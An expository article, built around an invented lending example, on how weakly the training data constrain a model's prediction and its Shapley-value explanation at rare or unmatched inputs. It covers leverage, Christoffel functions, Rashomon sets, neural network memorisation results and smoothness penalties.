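# Explaining a model's prediction at a rare input: how much the training data settle

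## Conditional means, training loss and rare inputs

A predictive model is a function that takes the recorded features of a case and returns a number, such as the expected delay on a loan or the probability of a disease. A training procedure chooses the function by comparing its outputs with the known outcomes of past cases. People who receive a prediction, or who must answer for one, often want an explanation of that single case. The law can require such an explanation in lending. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that, under United States credit rules, a lender that declines an application must notify the applicant and explain which attributes in its model contributed to the refusal.

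Many explanations of a model's prediction rest on averages over similar cases. Anyone with the data can compute and check these averages when there are many such cases. If an input has few or no similar cases, the data constrain the averages only weakly, and a flexible model can change its prediction there while fitting its training data almost as well.

In an invented example, a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains the outcome, which is the repayment delay in months, and two yes/no features: whether the borrower was a student and whether the borrower owned a home.

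| Student | Owns a home | Past loans | Model's prediction (months of delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 | 1.5 |
| yes | no | 1,990 | 2.0 |
| no | yes | 1,990 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 6,010 | 1.0 |

Each prediction equals the average delay of the loans in its row of the table. There are 2,000 students and 2,000 homeowners. If the two features were unrelated, about 400 borrowers would be both, but only ten are.

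### The function with the lowest squared error

Write x for the features of a case, y for its outcome and f for the model. The training loss is the average error over the n training rows, which for squared error is

L(f) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

In the lending example the training loss is 0.10, so a typical error is about a third of a month. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, distinguish the training loss from the expected loss, which is the same average taken over the whole distribution that produces the data. Because nobody observes that distribution, a training procedure minimises the training loss on a sample from it instead.

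The function with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among all cases with features x. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, give a proof that takes a few lines. Fix x and split the error into two parts, Y − f(x) = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − f(x)). Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because Y − m(x) averages to zero among cases with features x. What remains is

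E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = E[(Y − m(x))² | X = x] + (m(x) − f(x))².

The first term on the right is the scatter of outcomes around their average, and no choice of f reduces it. The second is zero exactly when f(x) = m(x). Students without a home were two months late on average, so predicting 2.5 months for them would add 0.25 to that group's mean squared error, however scattered their individual delays.

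Averaging over all inputs gives the version in Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(m(X) − f(X))²] + E[(Y − m(X))²].

Only the first term depends on the model. It is an average over X, so a gap between f and m at a given input is weighted by how often that input occurs.

The same algebra applies to the training rows, with the average of each group of matching rows in place of m. A model that can set a separate number for each of the four cells therefore reaches its lowest training loss by predicting the four cell averages, and the remaining loss of 0.10 comes from scatter within the cells. A model is expressive if it belongs to a class rich enough to change the output at one input while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere. Such a model has nearly the same freedom with many more features.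 Large neural networks are the usual example.

A cell average in a sample is still only an estimate of m(x). Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, shows that a fitted function can have a lower training loss than the true conditional mean because it has partly fitted the noise in the outcomes. A low training loss therefore does not prove that f equals m, even on the training rows.

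When yes/no outcomes are coded 1 and 0, the conditional mean is the probability of a yes. It also minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The conditional median minimises absolute error, so an explanation in terms of averages would misdescribe a model trained with that loss.

### Two explanations that rest on conditional means

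The simpler explanation is a sentence such as "the model predicts two months because borrowers like this one were two months late on average". This sentence describes outcomes, and for some methods it also describes the computation. In nearest-neighbour regression, which Chen and Shah analyse, the prediction is the average outcome of the k training rows closest to the new case, and the user can inspect those rows. For a neural network, the explanation is an inference. Training brought the loss near its minimum, and the conditional mean attains that minimum, so f(x) should be near m(x). This inference is sound for inputs that carry substantial weight in the loss, but it needs further support for other inputs.

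Attributions answer a different request, namely how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They start from a value function v(S), which assigns a prediction to the explained input x when only the features in the set S count as known. The conditional average is the choice

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where x_S stands for the values that x has on the features in S. It is a conditional mean of the model's output, and observed outcomes do not appear in it. With no features known, v(∅) is the average prediction over everybody. With all of them known, v is f(x) itself. In between, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the calculation as a filter on the training data: keep the rows that agree with x on the features in S, and average the model's predictions over them.

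The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, turns v into one number per feature. For M features, the attribution to feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out j. The second bracket is the change in the value when feature j becomes known after those in S. The first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. So φ_j is the average change that j makes when the features become known one at a time in random order.

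Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list four conditions that, as Shapley proved, only this formula meets. The attributions must add up to f(x) − v(∅); two features that always change v equally must receive equal shares; a feature that never changes v must receive nothing; and the attributions for a weighted sum of value functions must be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Shapley's proof applies to a given v and leaves the choice of v open, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi count several different "Shapley values" in use.

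Take an applicant with common values on both features, a student who does not own a home. The four values are:

- v(∅) = (10 × 1.5 + 1,990 × 2.0 + 1,990 × 0.5 + 6,010 × 1.0) / 10,000 = 1.100
- v(student) = (10 × 1.5 + 1,990 × 2.0) / 2,000 = 1.998
- v(no home) = (1,990 × 2.0 + 6,010 × 1.0) / 8,000 = 1.249
- v(student, no home) = 2.000

Two features can be ordered in two ways, and each ordering has weight one half. Being a student receives ½(1.998 − 1.100) + ½(2.000 − 1.249) = 0.82 months. Not owning a home receives ½(1.249 − 1.100) + ½(2.000 − 1.998) = 0.08 months. These sum to 0.90, the difference between the average prediction of 1.10 and this applicant's 2.00. The ten student homeowners have little effect on this calculation, visibly changing only v(student), which they lower from 2.000 to 1.998.

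The two explanations are the same when the model is exactly right. Covert and colleagues show that if f equals m, then v(S) equals E[Y | X_S = x_S], so the attributions divide up average outcomes. When f differs from m, the attributions still divide up f(x) correctly and can accurately explain a mistaken prediction. They also have the same mathematical basis as the model, since v(S) is the best squared-error prediction of the model's output from the features in S. Olsen and Christensen use this property to estimate v(S) by regression.

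A conditional average is one of several conventions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is suited to finding which features carry information about the prediction under the distribution that generated the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a marginal average, which draws the unknown features from the whole population regardless of the known ones, is suited to questions about changing a feature's value.

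### Three kinds of rare input

A rare input is an input, or a combination of feature values, that matches few or none of the n training rows. The number of matching rows is k. A small k can have three causes, which call for different remedies.

An input can be rare because one of its features has a rare value. Suppose the lender also recorded the currency of each borrower's salary, and three borrowers out of 10,000 were paid in Swiss francs. Any average conditional on a salary in Swiss francs is then based on at most three rows, whatever other features are also held fixed.

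A rare combination, such as the student who owns a home, is harder to notice because every value in it is common. Checking the features one by one finds 2,000 students and 2,000 homeowners, so neither value looks rare. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that making another feature known can only remove rows from the matching set. For this applicant, the set shrinks from 10,000 rows to 2,000 when one feature is known, and to ten when both are. The averages over one known feature are therefore well supported, but the prediction itself is not.

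The remaining case is an input outside the support. The support is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce; for continuous features, it consists of the points around which every neighbourhood has positive probability. If the lender has never lent to anyone under 18, a 17-year-old applicant lies outside it. More years of the same lending would add more student homeowners to the data but no 17-year-olds. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference about a conditional mean, or a similar conditional quantity, at points outside the support. At such a point, "the average outcome for cases like this" is undefined without an assumption that links the new point to the observed ones.

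An input with a count of zero may be unsupported or merely very rare. An input that occurs once in 10,000 cases on average is absent from about 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 independent rows. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how the data arose, such as the lender's rule about age.

Exact matching fails with continuous features because nearly every input is unmatched. If the lender records income to the cent, for example, hardly any two borrowers agree on all their features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case where the explained input shares no feature value with any other row. Once the first feature is known, only that input's row still matches, so that feature receives all of f(x) − v(∅). Averaging over the orderings then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of how the model works. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to a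 data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten features made all ten attributions identical. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids this problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a row must be to count.

The same difficulty has a mathematical form when the features have a continuous distribution. Each exact input then has probability zero, so changing a function at one such point doesn't change its expected loss. A conditional mean is also defined only up to sets of probability zero, so two functions that differ only on such a set are equally good versions of E[Y | X = x]. The value at a particular point is definite only under a further condition, such as m being continuous there. The lending example avoids this problem because all four of its cells have positive probability. The average delay of student homeowners is therefore a definite number, and the lender can use ten loans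 to estimate it.

### An average over rows and an explanation of one input

The training loss is an average over rows, while an explanation concerns one input. The ten student homeowners have a thousandth of the weight in the loss, and an input without matches has none. But the explanation of that same input depends directly on f(x): the average-outcome sentence is a claim about f(x) and m(x) at that point, and the Shapley attributions have to add up to f(x) − v(∅). Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that models with similar predictions also have similar conditional Shapley attributions, in the sense that the squared differences between the attributions, summed over features and averaged over the data distribution, never exceed the average squared difference between the predictions. This bound is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee similar attributions at a rare input. Two models can agree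 on 9,990 of the 10,000 loans, have nearly the same training loss, and still give a student who owns a home different predictions and different explanations. How different depends on the smallest rise in training loss at which the model class can move its prediction at that input by a given amount.

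## How far a prediction can move at the same training loss

The expected squared error depends on the model only through E[(f(X) − m(X))²], the model's average squared gap from the conditional mean. If f(x) = m(x) at some input x, and we move the prediction there by δ while leaving every other prediction alone, the squared gap at x becomes δ². The expected loss therefore rises by pδ², where p is the probability of drawing an input equal to x. For example, about one borrower in a thousand is a student homeowner. If a model's prediction for them differs from the conditional mean by one month, and its other predictions all equal the conditional mean, its expected loss is only about 0.001 above the minimum.

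### The price of a change at one input

The same calculation works on the training rows, and there it needs no assumption about the distribution. Suppose k of the n rows match x, and let ȳ be the average outcome in those k rows. Moving the prediction from f(x) to f(x) + δ leaves the other n − k errors as they were. In each matching row the squared error changes by δ² − 2δ(yᵢ − f(x)). Adding these changes up and dividing by n gives

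rise in training loss = (k/n) [δ² − 2δ(ȳ − f(x))].

If the model already predicts the average label, f(x) = ȳ, the second term is zero and the training loss rises by (k/n)δ². If k = 0, the loss does not change for any δ, because f(x) does not appear in it.

When f(x) differs from the average label ȳ, the change in training loss depends on the direction of the move. The rise can also be written as (k/n)[(f(x) + δ − ȳ)² − (f(x) − ȳ)²], which is negative for moves towards ȳ. Suppose the lender's model predicted 1.8 months for the ten student homeowners, whose average delay was 1.5. Lowering the prediction to 1.5 would reduce the training loss by 0.00009, and lowering it further to 1.2 would return the loss to its original value. The predictions that fit about equally well are therefore centred on ȳ, whatever the model currently predicts. If f(x) is the true conditional mean, ȳ − f(x) is the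 average noise in the matching rows, and the second term in the formula is the reduction in loss from fitting that noise, which Wainwright analyses as "optimism".

If a class of models can change its prediction at one input without changing any others, the smallest rise in training loss needed to move that prediction by δ from its value at the lowest loss is (k/n)δ². If we are willing to ignore a rise of up to ε, every prediction within √(εn/k) of ȳ is acceptable. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, which is one per cent of the lender's training loss, this half-width is as follows:

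| Matching rows, k | Price of a one-month change | Half-width at ε = 0.001 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1,990 | 0.199 | 0.07 |

Within the tolerance, the prediction for a student who owns a home can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 months. At 0.5, this borrower looks like the other homeowners, and at 2.5, like a worse risk than anyone else in the data. For a student who doesn't own a home, the prediction can only range from 1.93 to 2.07 months within the same tolerance.

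The near-best models are those in a class whose loss is within ε of the lowest. The literature calls them the Rashomon set. One of several measures of how much they disagree is the largest possible difference between their predictions for a case, which *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) lists as the "viable prediction range". It is twice the half-width in the table, or two months for the student homeowner.

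### Yes/no outcomes and log loss

Models that predict probabilities are usually trained to minimise log loss, the cross-entropy loss of the previous section. Suppose the lender records defaults as label 1, and exactly one of the 10,000 rows matches the input. That row has label 1. If the model gives it a default probability of 0.99, its log loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.010. If the model gives it 0.01 instead, the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.605. Moving the prediction from near-certain default to near-certain repayment, against the only relevant label in the data, therefore adds 4.595 / 10,000, or about 0.00046, to the training loss.

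For k matching rows of which a share q have label 1, the lowest loss is at a prediction of q, and moving to p costs

(k/n) [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The factor k/n is the same as before, and the increase in training loss is again zero when there are no matches.

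Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than squared error does. A completely wrong prediction on the same single row would add only 0.0001 to the squared error, but log loss becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that happened. In practice, log loss still allows a wide range of predictions. At a tolerance of 0.001, the prediction for one row with label 1 can be any probability above about 0.000045. With ten rows, five of them with label 1, the prediction can be anything from 0.035 to 0.965.

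### How the model class changes the price

The increase in training loss of (k/n)δ² applies to a class that can change one prediction without changing the rest. Many models can't do this. For example, raising a straight line at one point requires shifting or tilting the whole line, which changes the predictions for other training rows and adds to the increase in loss.

The calculation is exact for least squares in any linear class, meaning all weighted sums of a fixed list of functions φ₁, …, φ_p. Straight lines, polynomials of a given degree and tables with one free number per cell are all linear classes. Let f̂ be the member with the lowest training loss. Any other member is f̂ + h for some h in the class, and its loss is

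L(f̂ + h) = L(f̂) + (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)² − (2/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) h(xᵢ).

The last sum must be zero, since otherwise a small step along h or −h would lower the loss, and f̂ already has the lowest. So the rise in loss is the average of h² over the training rows. To move the prediction at x by δ as cheaply as possible, choose the h with h(x) = δ that has the smallest average square. Writing h = δg gives

price = δ² Λ(x), where Λ(x) = min { (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ)² : g in the class, g(x) = 1 }.

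Mathematicians call Λ the Christoffel function and were studying it for polynomials long before machine learning. Lasserre and Pauwels (2017), in *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in Machine Learning*, prove that exactly one function g attains the minimum and give a formula for it. Grivet, Henrion and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable anomaly detection via a univariate Christoffel function*, use Λ to detect anomalies, because a low value marks an input that lies away from the data.

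Let v(x) be the column of values φ₁(x), …, φ_p(x), and let M be the average of v(xᵢ)v(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training rows. If M has an inverse, then Λ(x) = 1/(v(x)ᵀM⁻¹v(x)). Regression software already reports nearly the same quantity under the name of leverage,

ℓ(x) = v(x)ᵀ (Σ v(xᵢ)v(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ v(x).

At a training row x, the leverage ℓ(x) is the amount by which the fitted value moves when that row's outcome moves by one unit. It is related to Λ by Λ(x) = 1/(n ℓ(x)). Moving the prediction at x by δ therefore raises the training loss by at least δ²/(n ℓ(x)), and if the loss may rise by at most ε, the prediction can move by up to √(ε n ℓ(x)) in either direction. *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (Pauwels, Bach and Vert, 2018) proves the matching identity for a version of Λ with a smoothness penalty.

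*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the near-best models of a linear class as an ellipsoid in coefficient space, centred on the least-squares solution. The half-width at x is how much the prediction changes from the centre of this ellipsoid to the point on its surface farthest in the direction v(x).

The lending example shows how much depends on the class. The four cell averages happen to be additive: being a student adds one month of delay, owning a home takes off half a month, and 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 is the average for student homeowners. So an additive model, with a constant and one coefficient per feature, makes the same four predictions as the table with four free numbers and has the same training loss of 0.10. The price of moving the prediction for student homeowners is very different:

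- With four free numbers, the leverage is 1/10 and the price is 0.001δ². The half-width at ε = 0.001 is 1.00 month.
- In the additive class, the leverage is 0.00116 and the price is 0.086δ². The half-width is 0.11 months.

In the additive class, adding a month to the prediction for student homeowners while raising the training loss as little as possible also adds 0.43 months for students without a home and for other homeowners, and subtracts 0.14 months for everyone else. Those three groups contain thousands of loans, and their errors account for almost all of the rise in loss, while the ten loans to student homeowners account for about one per cent. If the lender deleted those ten loans, the half-width would stay at 0.11 months in the additive class but would have no limit in the class with four free numbers. The additive class therefore limits the prediction mainly by assuming that the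 two effects add up, and ten loans provide only a weak test of that assumption.

The gap between classes can be even wider with a continuous feature. Suppose the lender also records income, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training rows, and an applicant's income is four standard deviations above the mean. For a straight line in income, M is the identity matrix, so Λ(4) = 1/(1 + 4²) = 1/17. Moving this applicant's prediction by δ therefore raises the training loss by at least δ²/17, and the half-width is 0.13 months. For a move of one month, the smallest rise in loss comes from adding the line g(z) = (1 + 4z)/17, which raises the prediction by 1 month at z = 4 and by 0.29 at z = 1, and lowers it by 0.18 at z = −1. If the model instead has a free coefficient for each income value, and only one past loan has this applicant's income, the leverage is 1 and the half-width is 3.16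 months.

Polynomials lie in between. For a normally distributed income, the smallest increase in training loss needed to move the prediction at x = 4 by δ falls from δ²/17 for a line to about δ²/130 for a quadratic and δ²/580 for a cubic. The half-widths are 0.36 months for the quadratic and 0.76 months for the cubic. The decline is much faster where the data distribution produces no inputs. Grivet and colleagues cite a result that, for distributions with bounded support, 1/Λ(x) grows at least exponentially with the degree of the polynomial at a point outside the support, and at most polynomially at a point in its interior. A modest gain in flexibility can therefore allow the prediction at an input outside the support to change with almost no increase in training loss, while predictions in the middle of the data remain well fixed.

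If k of the n training rows have the same features as x, moving the prediction at x by δ raises the training loss by at least (k/n)δ² in any linear class. The smallest possible increase is δ²/(n ℓ(x)), and *Leverage*, a set of course slides from Dalhousie University, gives the rule that r rows with the same features each have a leverage of at most 1/r. In a class that can change the prediction at x alone, the increase is exactly (k/n)δ². If no training row matches x, there is no such lower bound. A polynomial of high enough degree can be zero at every training input and one at x, and adding any multiple of it to the model leaves the training loss unchanged.

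### What neural networks can fit

Neural networks are not linear classes, so leverage does not give an exact relation between training loss and how far their predictions can move. Mathematicians have proved that networks of moderate size can take arbitrary values at finitely many points, a property called finite-sample expressivity or memorisation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any n distinct inputs with d features, such a network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs.

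Their construction projects all inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them distinct, and sorts them. Each input gets its own hidden unit, which outputs zero until the projection passes a threshold just below that input. The lowest input therefore activates one unit, the next activates two, and the highest activates all n. The output weights can then be set one at a time, from the lowest unit up. The first weight makes the output right at the lowest input, and each further weight corrects the output at the next input without changing it at the earlier ones. The network needs n thresholds, n output weights and d numbers for the direction.

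The theorem applies to a rare input if we add that input to the list as point n + 1 and choose any value for it. If the lender had 10,000 loans with 20 features and no two alike, a network with 20,022 weights could reproduce any given model's outputs on all 10,000 loans and return the chosen value for an unmatched applicant. Networks of this class can therefore change the prediction at an unmatched input without changing the training loss. At an input with k matches, the same argument gives a loss increase of (k/n)δ² for a change of δ in the prediction, since the network can change the output shared by those k rows and keep all the others.

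Later proofs use smaller networks. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, show that two hidden layers suffice to fit the points if the product of their widths is about four times the number of points. For 10,001 points, layers of 204 and 200 units are enough. They also prove that two layers of 70 units cannot fit some sets of 10,001 points, whatever the weights. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) constructs networks only two units wide that fit any finite set of labelled points if they have enough layers.

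The number of weights a network needs depends on what it has to fit. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) reviews the current bounds. Fitting arbitrary real-valued outcomes at N points requires a number of weights proportional to N. If the outcomes come from a limited list and the inputs are not too close together, on the order of √N weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reaches this smaller number by packing many labels into the digits of each weight, which requires high numerical precision. A trained network that stores each weight in a few bytes could not use that construction for large N.

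Most of these theorems concern fully connected networks. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) extends them to image networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts. For such a network, a shifted copy of an image counts as a match, so k can be larger than a search for identical images suggests. For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports a theoretical bound that is again of order √N, for N sequences with one label each. It also reports measured capacities of roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. In one of the measurements, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. So training may not store a value that the network could hold, especially for a case that appears only once.

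Standard training can find networks that fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of 50,000 training images, in ten classes, with random ones. With unchanged training settings, an image network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 per cent accuracy on these labels. On new images it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A larger network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels on more than a million images in 1,000 classes. These experiments don't show two models with the same loss on the same labels, because the random labels replaced the true ones. But the same researchers point out that a linear model with more coefficients than rows can easily be made to fit the true training labels and random labels on the test data at the same time. Such a model fits the training set perfectly and is useless on the test set. Its weights are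 also much larger than those ordinary training tends to find, so the training procedure may rule it out even though the training loss does not.

The theorems guarantee the output only at the listed points and leave the output between them open. A ReLU network is continuous, so a change at x spreads to inputs close to x, including any nearby training rows. A sharp change at a single point may need large weights, which many training procedures penalize. Networks in the class can differ at x without any increase in training loss, but the ones a lender would get from training the network ten times may differ by much less. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes this distinction by reserving the name "empirical Rashomon set" for the near-best models that particular training procedures reach.

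### Residuals of the matching rows and the choice of tolerance

A good objection to the argument so far is that the training data do contain evidence against predicting 2.5 months for student homeowners, but averaging the loss over all 10,000 loans makes it hard to see. Raising the prediction from 1.5 to 2.5 months adds only 0.001 to that average because it affects only ten loans. Anyone who looked at those ten separately would notice the change at once. If outcomes scatter equally in all cells, their mean squared error rises from 0.10 to 1.10. Individual delays typically lie about a third of a month from their average, so nearly all ten borrowers would have repaid well before the model expected.

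The tolerance of 0.001 was a round number, and the objection shows that it was far too generous as a measure of what the data can rule out. A better value comes from sampling noise. If the outcomes at x are independent with variance σ² around m(x), their average ȳ has a standard error of σ/√k, and the usual 95 per cent interval for m(x) is ȳ ± 1.96σ/√k. Putting the edge of this interval into the price formula gives

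ε = (k/n) × 1.96² σ²/k = 3.84 σ²/n.

The number of matches cancels, so one tolerance serves for every input. Taking the training loss of 0.10 as an estimate of σ², it is 3.84 × 0.10/10,000 = 0.0000384, about a twenty-sixth of the earlier value. The half-width √(εn/k) becomes 0.62/√k months:

- With 100 matches it is 0.06 months.
- With ten matches it is 0.20 months, so the prediction for student homeowners must lie between about 1.3 and 1.7.
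- With one match it is 0.62 months, more than the half-month by which homeowners and non-homeowners differ.
- With no match there is still no limit.

So the objection succeeds where there are labels. Ten labels constrain the prediction. A single label constrains it weakly, and the figure of 0.62 relies on the scatter in the other cells, because one loan is not enough to estimate how much outcomes in its own cell scatter around their conditional mean. The objection does not apply where there are no labels, because there are no residuals to inspect.

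For linear classes, the same tolerance turns the half-width √(ε n ℓ(x)) into 1.96σ√ℓ(x), as in the textbook confidence interval for a regression line. In the additive class it is 0.02 months for student homeowners, a tenth of the width in the class with four free numbers. For log loss the corresponding tolerance is 1.92/n, where 1.92 is half of 3.84 because log loss is the negative log-likelihood itself. With this tolerance, ten rows with five defaults allow probabilities from about 0.22 to 0.78, rather than from 0.035 to 0.965. Each of these intervals applies to one input chosen beforehand. Covering all four cells of the lending table at once with 95 per cent confidence would require a factor of 9.49 instead of 3.84.

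Another defect of setting the tolerance as a fixed share of the loss is that the half-width, √(εn/k), grows as irrelevant rows are added. If the lender added 990,000 loans, none of them to student homeowners, the half-width at ε = 0.001 would grow from one month to ten, even though the evidence about student homeowners had not changed. If the tolerance is set from sampling noise, the half-width does not depend on n.

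The larger tolerance is still useful because it describes how people choose models. A team comparing two models by overall loss may treat 0.100 and 0.101 as a tie and decide on speed or simplicity. The chosen model's predictions for student homeowners could then be a month off, and the loss alone would not reveal it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* uses loss on held-out data to define near-best models. This removes the advantage of fitting noise, but errors on rare inputs are still diluted. A held-out set of 2,000 similar loans would contain about two student homeowners, who would again carry a thousandth of the weight. An ε of 0.001 is thus a reasonable allowance for what a comparison of losses overlooks, while 3.84σ²/n is the appropriate value for what the labels rule out.

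Residuals are a poor check at inputs with high leverage, where they are often small because, as *Leverage* notes, the fit has moved towards the observed outcome. With one matching row and a free coefficient, the leverage ℓ is 1 and the residual is always zero, whatever the outcome was. A small residual there is no evidence that the prediction is right. The remedy is to leave the row out, refit the model and compare the new prediction with the outcome. Least squares doesn't require the refitting, since the error without the row equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − ℓ. With ten matching rows and a free coefficient, this multiplies the residual by 1/0.9. With one matching row, the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because the model has nothing else from which to predict that outcome.

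### The order of checks

The first check, which takes the least work, is to count the training rows that match the input on all its features. If there are none, the training loss does not directly limit the prediction, and any limit comes from the model class or the training procedure. If there are k matches, the half-width is 1.96σ/√k for a model that can change that prediction without changing any others.

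The next step is to compute the leverage of the input in the class that produced the model. The formula uses only the features, so it also works for a new applicant whose outcome is unknown. The slides recommend flagging any leverage above 2p/n, where p is the number of coefficients. Student homeowners exceed this threshold in both the additive class and the class with four free numbers, but their half-widths in the two classes differ by a factor of about nine, so the half-width is more informative than the flag. If the half-width is much smaller than the count suggests, as in the additive class, data on other groups of borrowers constrain the prediction through the form of the model, and that form needs its own justification. For a neural network trained on squared error, one can treat the outputs of the last hidden layer as the functions φ and compute the leverage in that linear class.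 If the last layer is at its least-squares optimum, the resulting half-width is a lower bound, because the full network can also change its earlier layers.

The next step is to examine the residuals of the matching rows as a group, leaving rows out where the leverage is high. If their average is more than about two standard errors from zero, the model's prediction is away from ȳ and conflicts with the labels at that input, however low the overall loss. For the ten student homeowners, the standard error is 0.1 months, so an average residual of 0.3 months would be enough to reject the model's prediction for this group.

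## What holds the prediction in place when the data do not

A trained model returns a number for every input, including inputs that match no training row. If the training loss is the same whatever the number, some other part of the training procedure determines it. The lender's records give a case small enough to follow by hand. Delete the ten loans to student homeowners, so that k = 0 in that cell, and fit

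f = a + b·student + c·home + e·student·home

by gradient descent, which starts from some initial coefficients and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The 9,990 remaining loans fix three cell predictions, at 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 months, and leave the fourth open.

| Training procedure | Prediction for a student homeowner (months) |
|---|---|
| No product term (the additive class) | 1.50 |
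| Yes = 1, no = 0; all coefficients start at zero | 1.50 |
| Yes = 1, no = 0; e starts at 0.7 | 2.20 |
| Yes = 1, no = −1; all coefficients start at zero | 0.00 |
| Yes = 1, no = −1; a very small penalty on b², c² and e² | 1.17 |

All five models agree on every remaining loan and have the same training loss. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the product student·home is zero in every row, so changing e does not affect the loss and gradient descent leaves e at its starting value. With no coded as −1, all four coefficients move, but each step is a combination of the rows (1, student, home, student·home) for the three observed cells. The row for student homeowners, (1, 1, 1, 1), is at right angles to all three, so the prediction for that cell stays at zero. A small penalty on everything except the constant moves it to 1.17, the average of the other three cells. The coding of a yes/no feature,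 which few people would think of as an assumption about student homeowners, changes their prediction here by a month and a half.

The optimiser also matters when a few matching rows exist. If the ten loans are put back and each cell has its own parameter, starting at zero, gradient descent closes the gap between each cell's prediction and its average at a rate proportional to the number of loans in the cell. By the time a cell with 1,990 loans has closed 99.9 per cent of its gap, the cell with ten loans has closed about 3.4 per cent. A model that stops training there predicts 0.05 months for student homeowners instead of 1.5, and its training loss is only about 0.002 above the minimum.

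### Smoothness penalties and neighbouring rows

For a continuous feature such as income, a smoothness penalty is the usual way to determine the prediction between and beyond the data. Training minimises the training loss plus λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ grows as f changes more sharply and λ sets the penalty's weight. Neighbouring rows then constrain the prediction, because a sharp change in f between them raises the penalty.

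Beyond the highest income in the training data, the prediction depends on what the norm measures. Suppose the highest income among past borrowers is three standard deviations above the mean, where the predicted delay is 0.6 months and falling by 0.2 months per standard deviation. A new applicant's income is five standard deviations above the mean. A penalty on the squared slope keeps the prediction at 0.6 months, much as a random forest would. A penalty on the squared second derivative continues the straight line, which gives 0.2. A penalty on the squared slope plus the squared size of f makes the prediction decay towards zero, which gives 0.08. If the lender had subtracted the average delay of 1.10 months before training, this last penalty would instead pull the prediction towards that average, which gives 1.03.

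The price of a change has a counterpart for penalised fits. Pauwels and colleagues define the penalised Christoffel function as

C_λ(x) = min { ∫ g(z)² p(z) dz + λ‖g‖² : g(x) = 1 },

where p is the density of the inputs. By the same expansion as for least squares without a penalty, moving the prediction at x by δ from the best penalised fit raises the penalised loss by at least δ²C_λ(x). Their main example is a Sobolev class, which contains functions of d features whose derivatives up to order s have finite average squares, with s > d/2. As λ goes to zero, they prove that

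C_λ(x) ≈ c · λ^(d/2s) · p(x)^(1 − d/2s)

wherever p is continuous and positive, with a constant c that depends only on the class. If x lies outside the support, C_λ(x) is at most of order λ.

With one feature and a penalty on the first derivative, the g that least increases the sum of training loss and penalty is a spike at x that falls off exponentially over a distance w = √(λ/p(x)). It increases the sum by 2√(λp(x)), half from the training loss and half from the penalty. The table assumes a normally distributed income and λ = 0.0001. Its last column gives the number of exact matches, out of 10,000 rows, that would produce the same increase without a penalty.

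| Income (standard deviations above the mean) | Density | Width w | Price of a one-month change | Equivalent matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.016 | 0.0126 | 126 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.0046 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.150 | 0.0013 | 13 |

The density at three standard deviations from the mean is a ninetieth of the density at the mean, but changing the prediction there still raises the penalized loss by about a tenth as much as the same change at the mean. Where rows are sparse, the penalty spreads the change over a wider range of inputs, so rows from further away constrain the prediction. This is useful if the conditional mean is smooth over that distance, but otherwise it is misleading.

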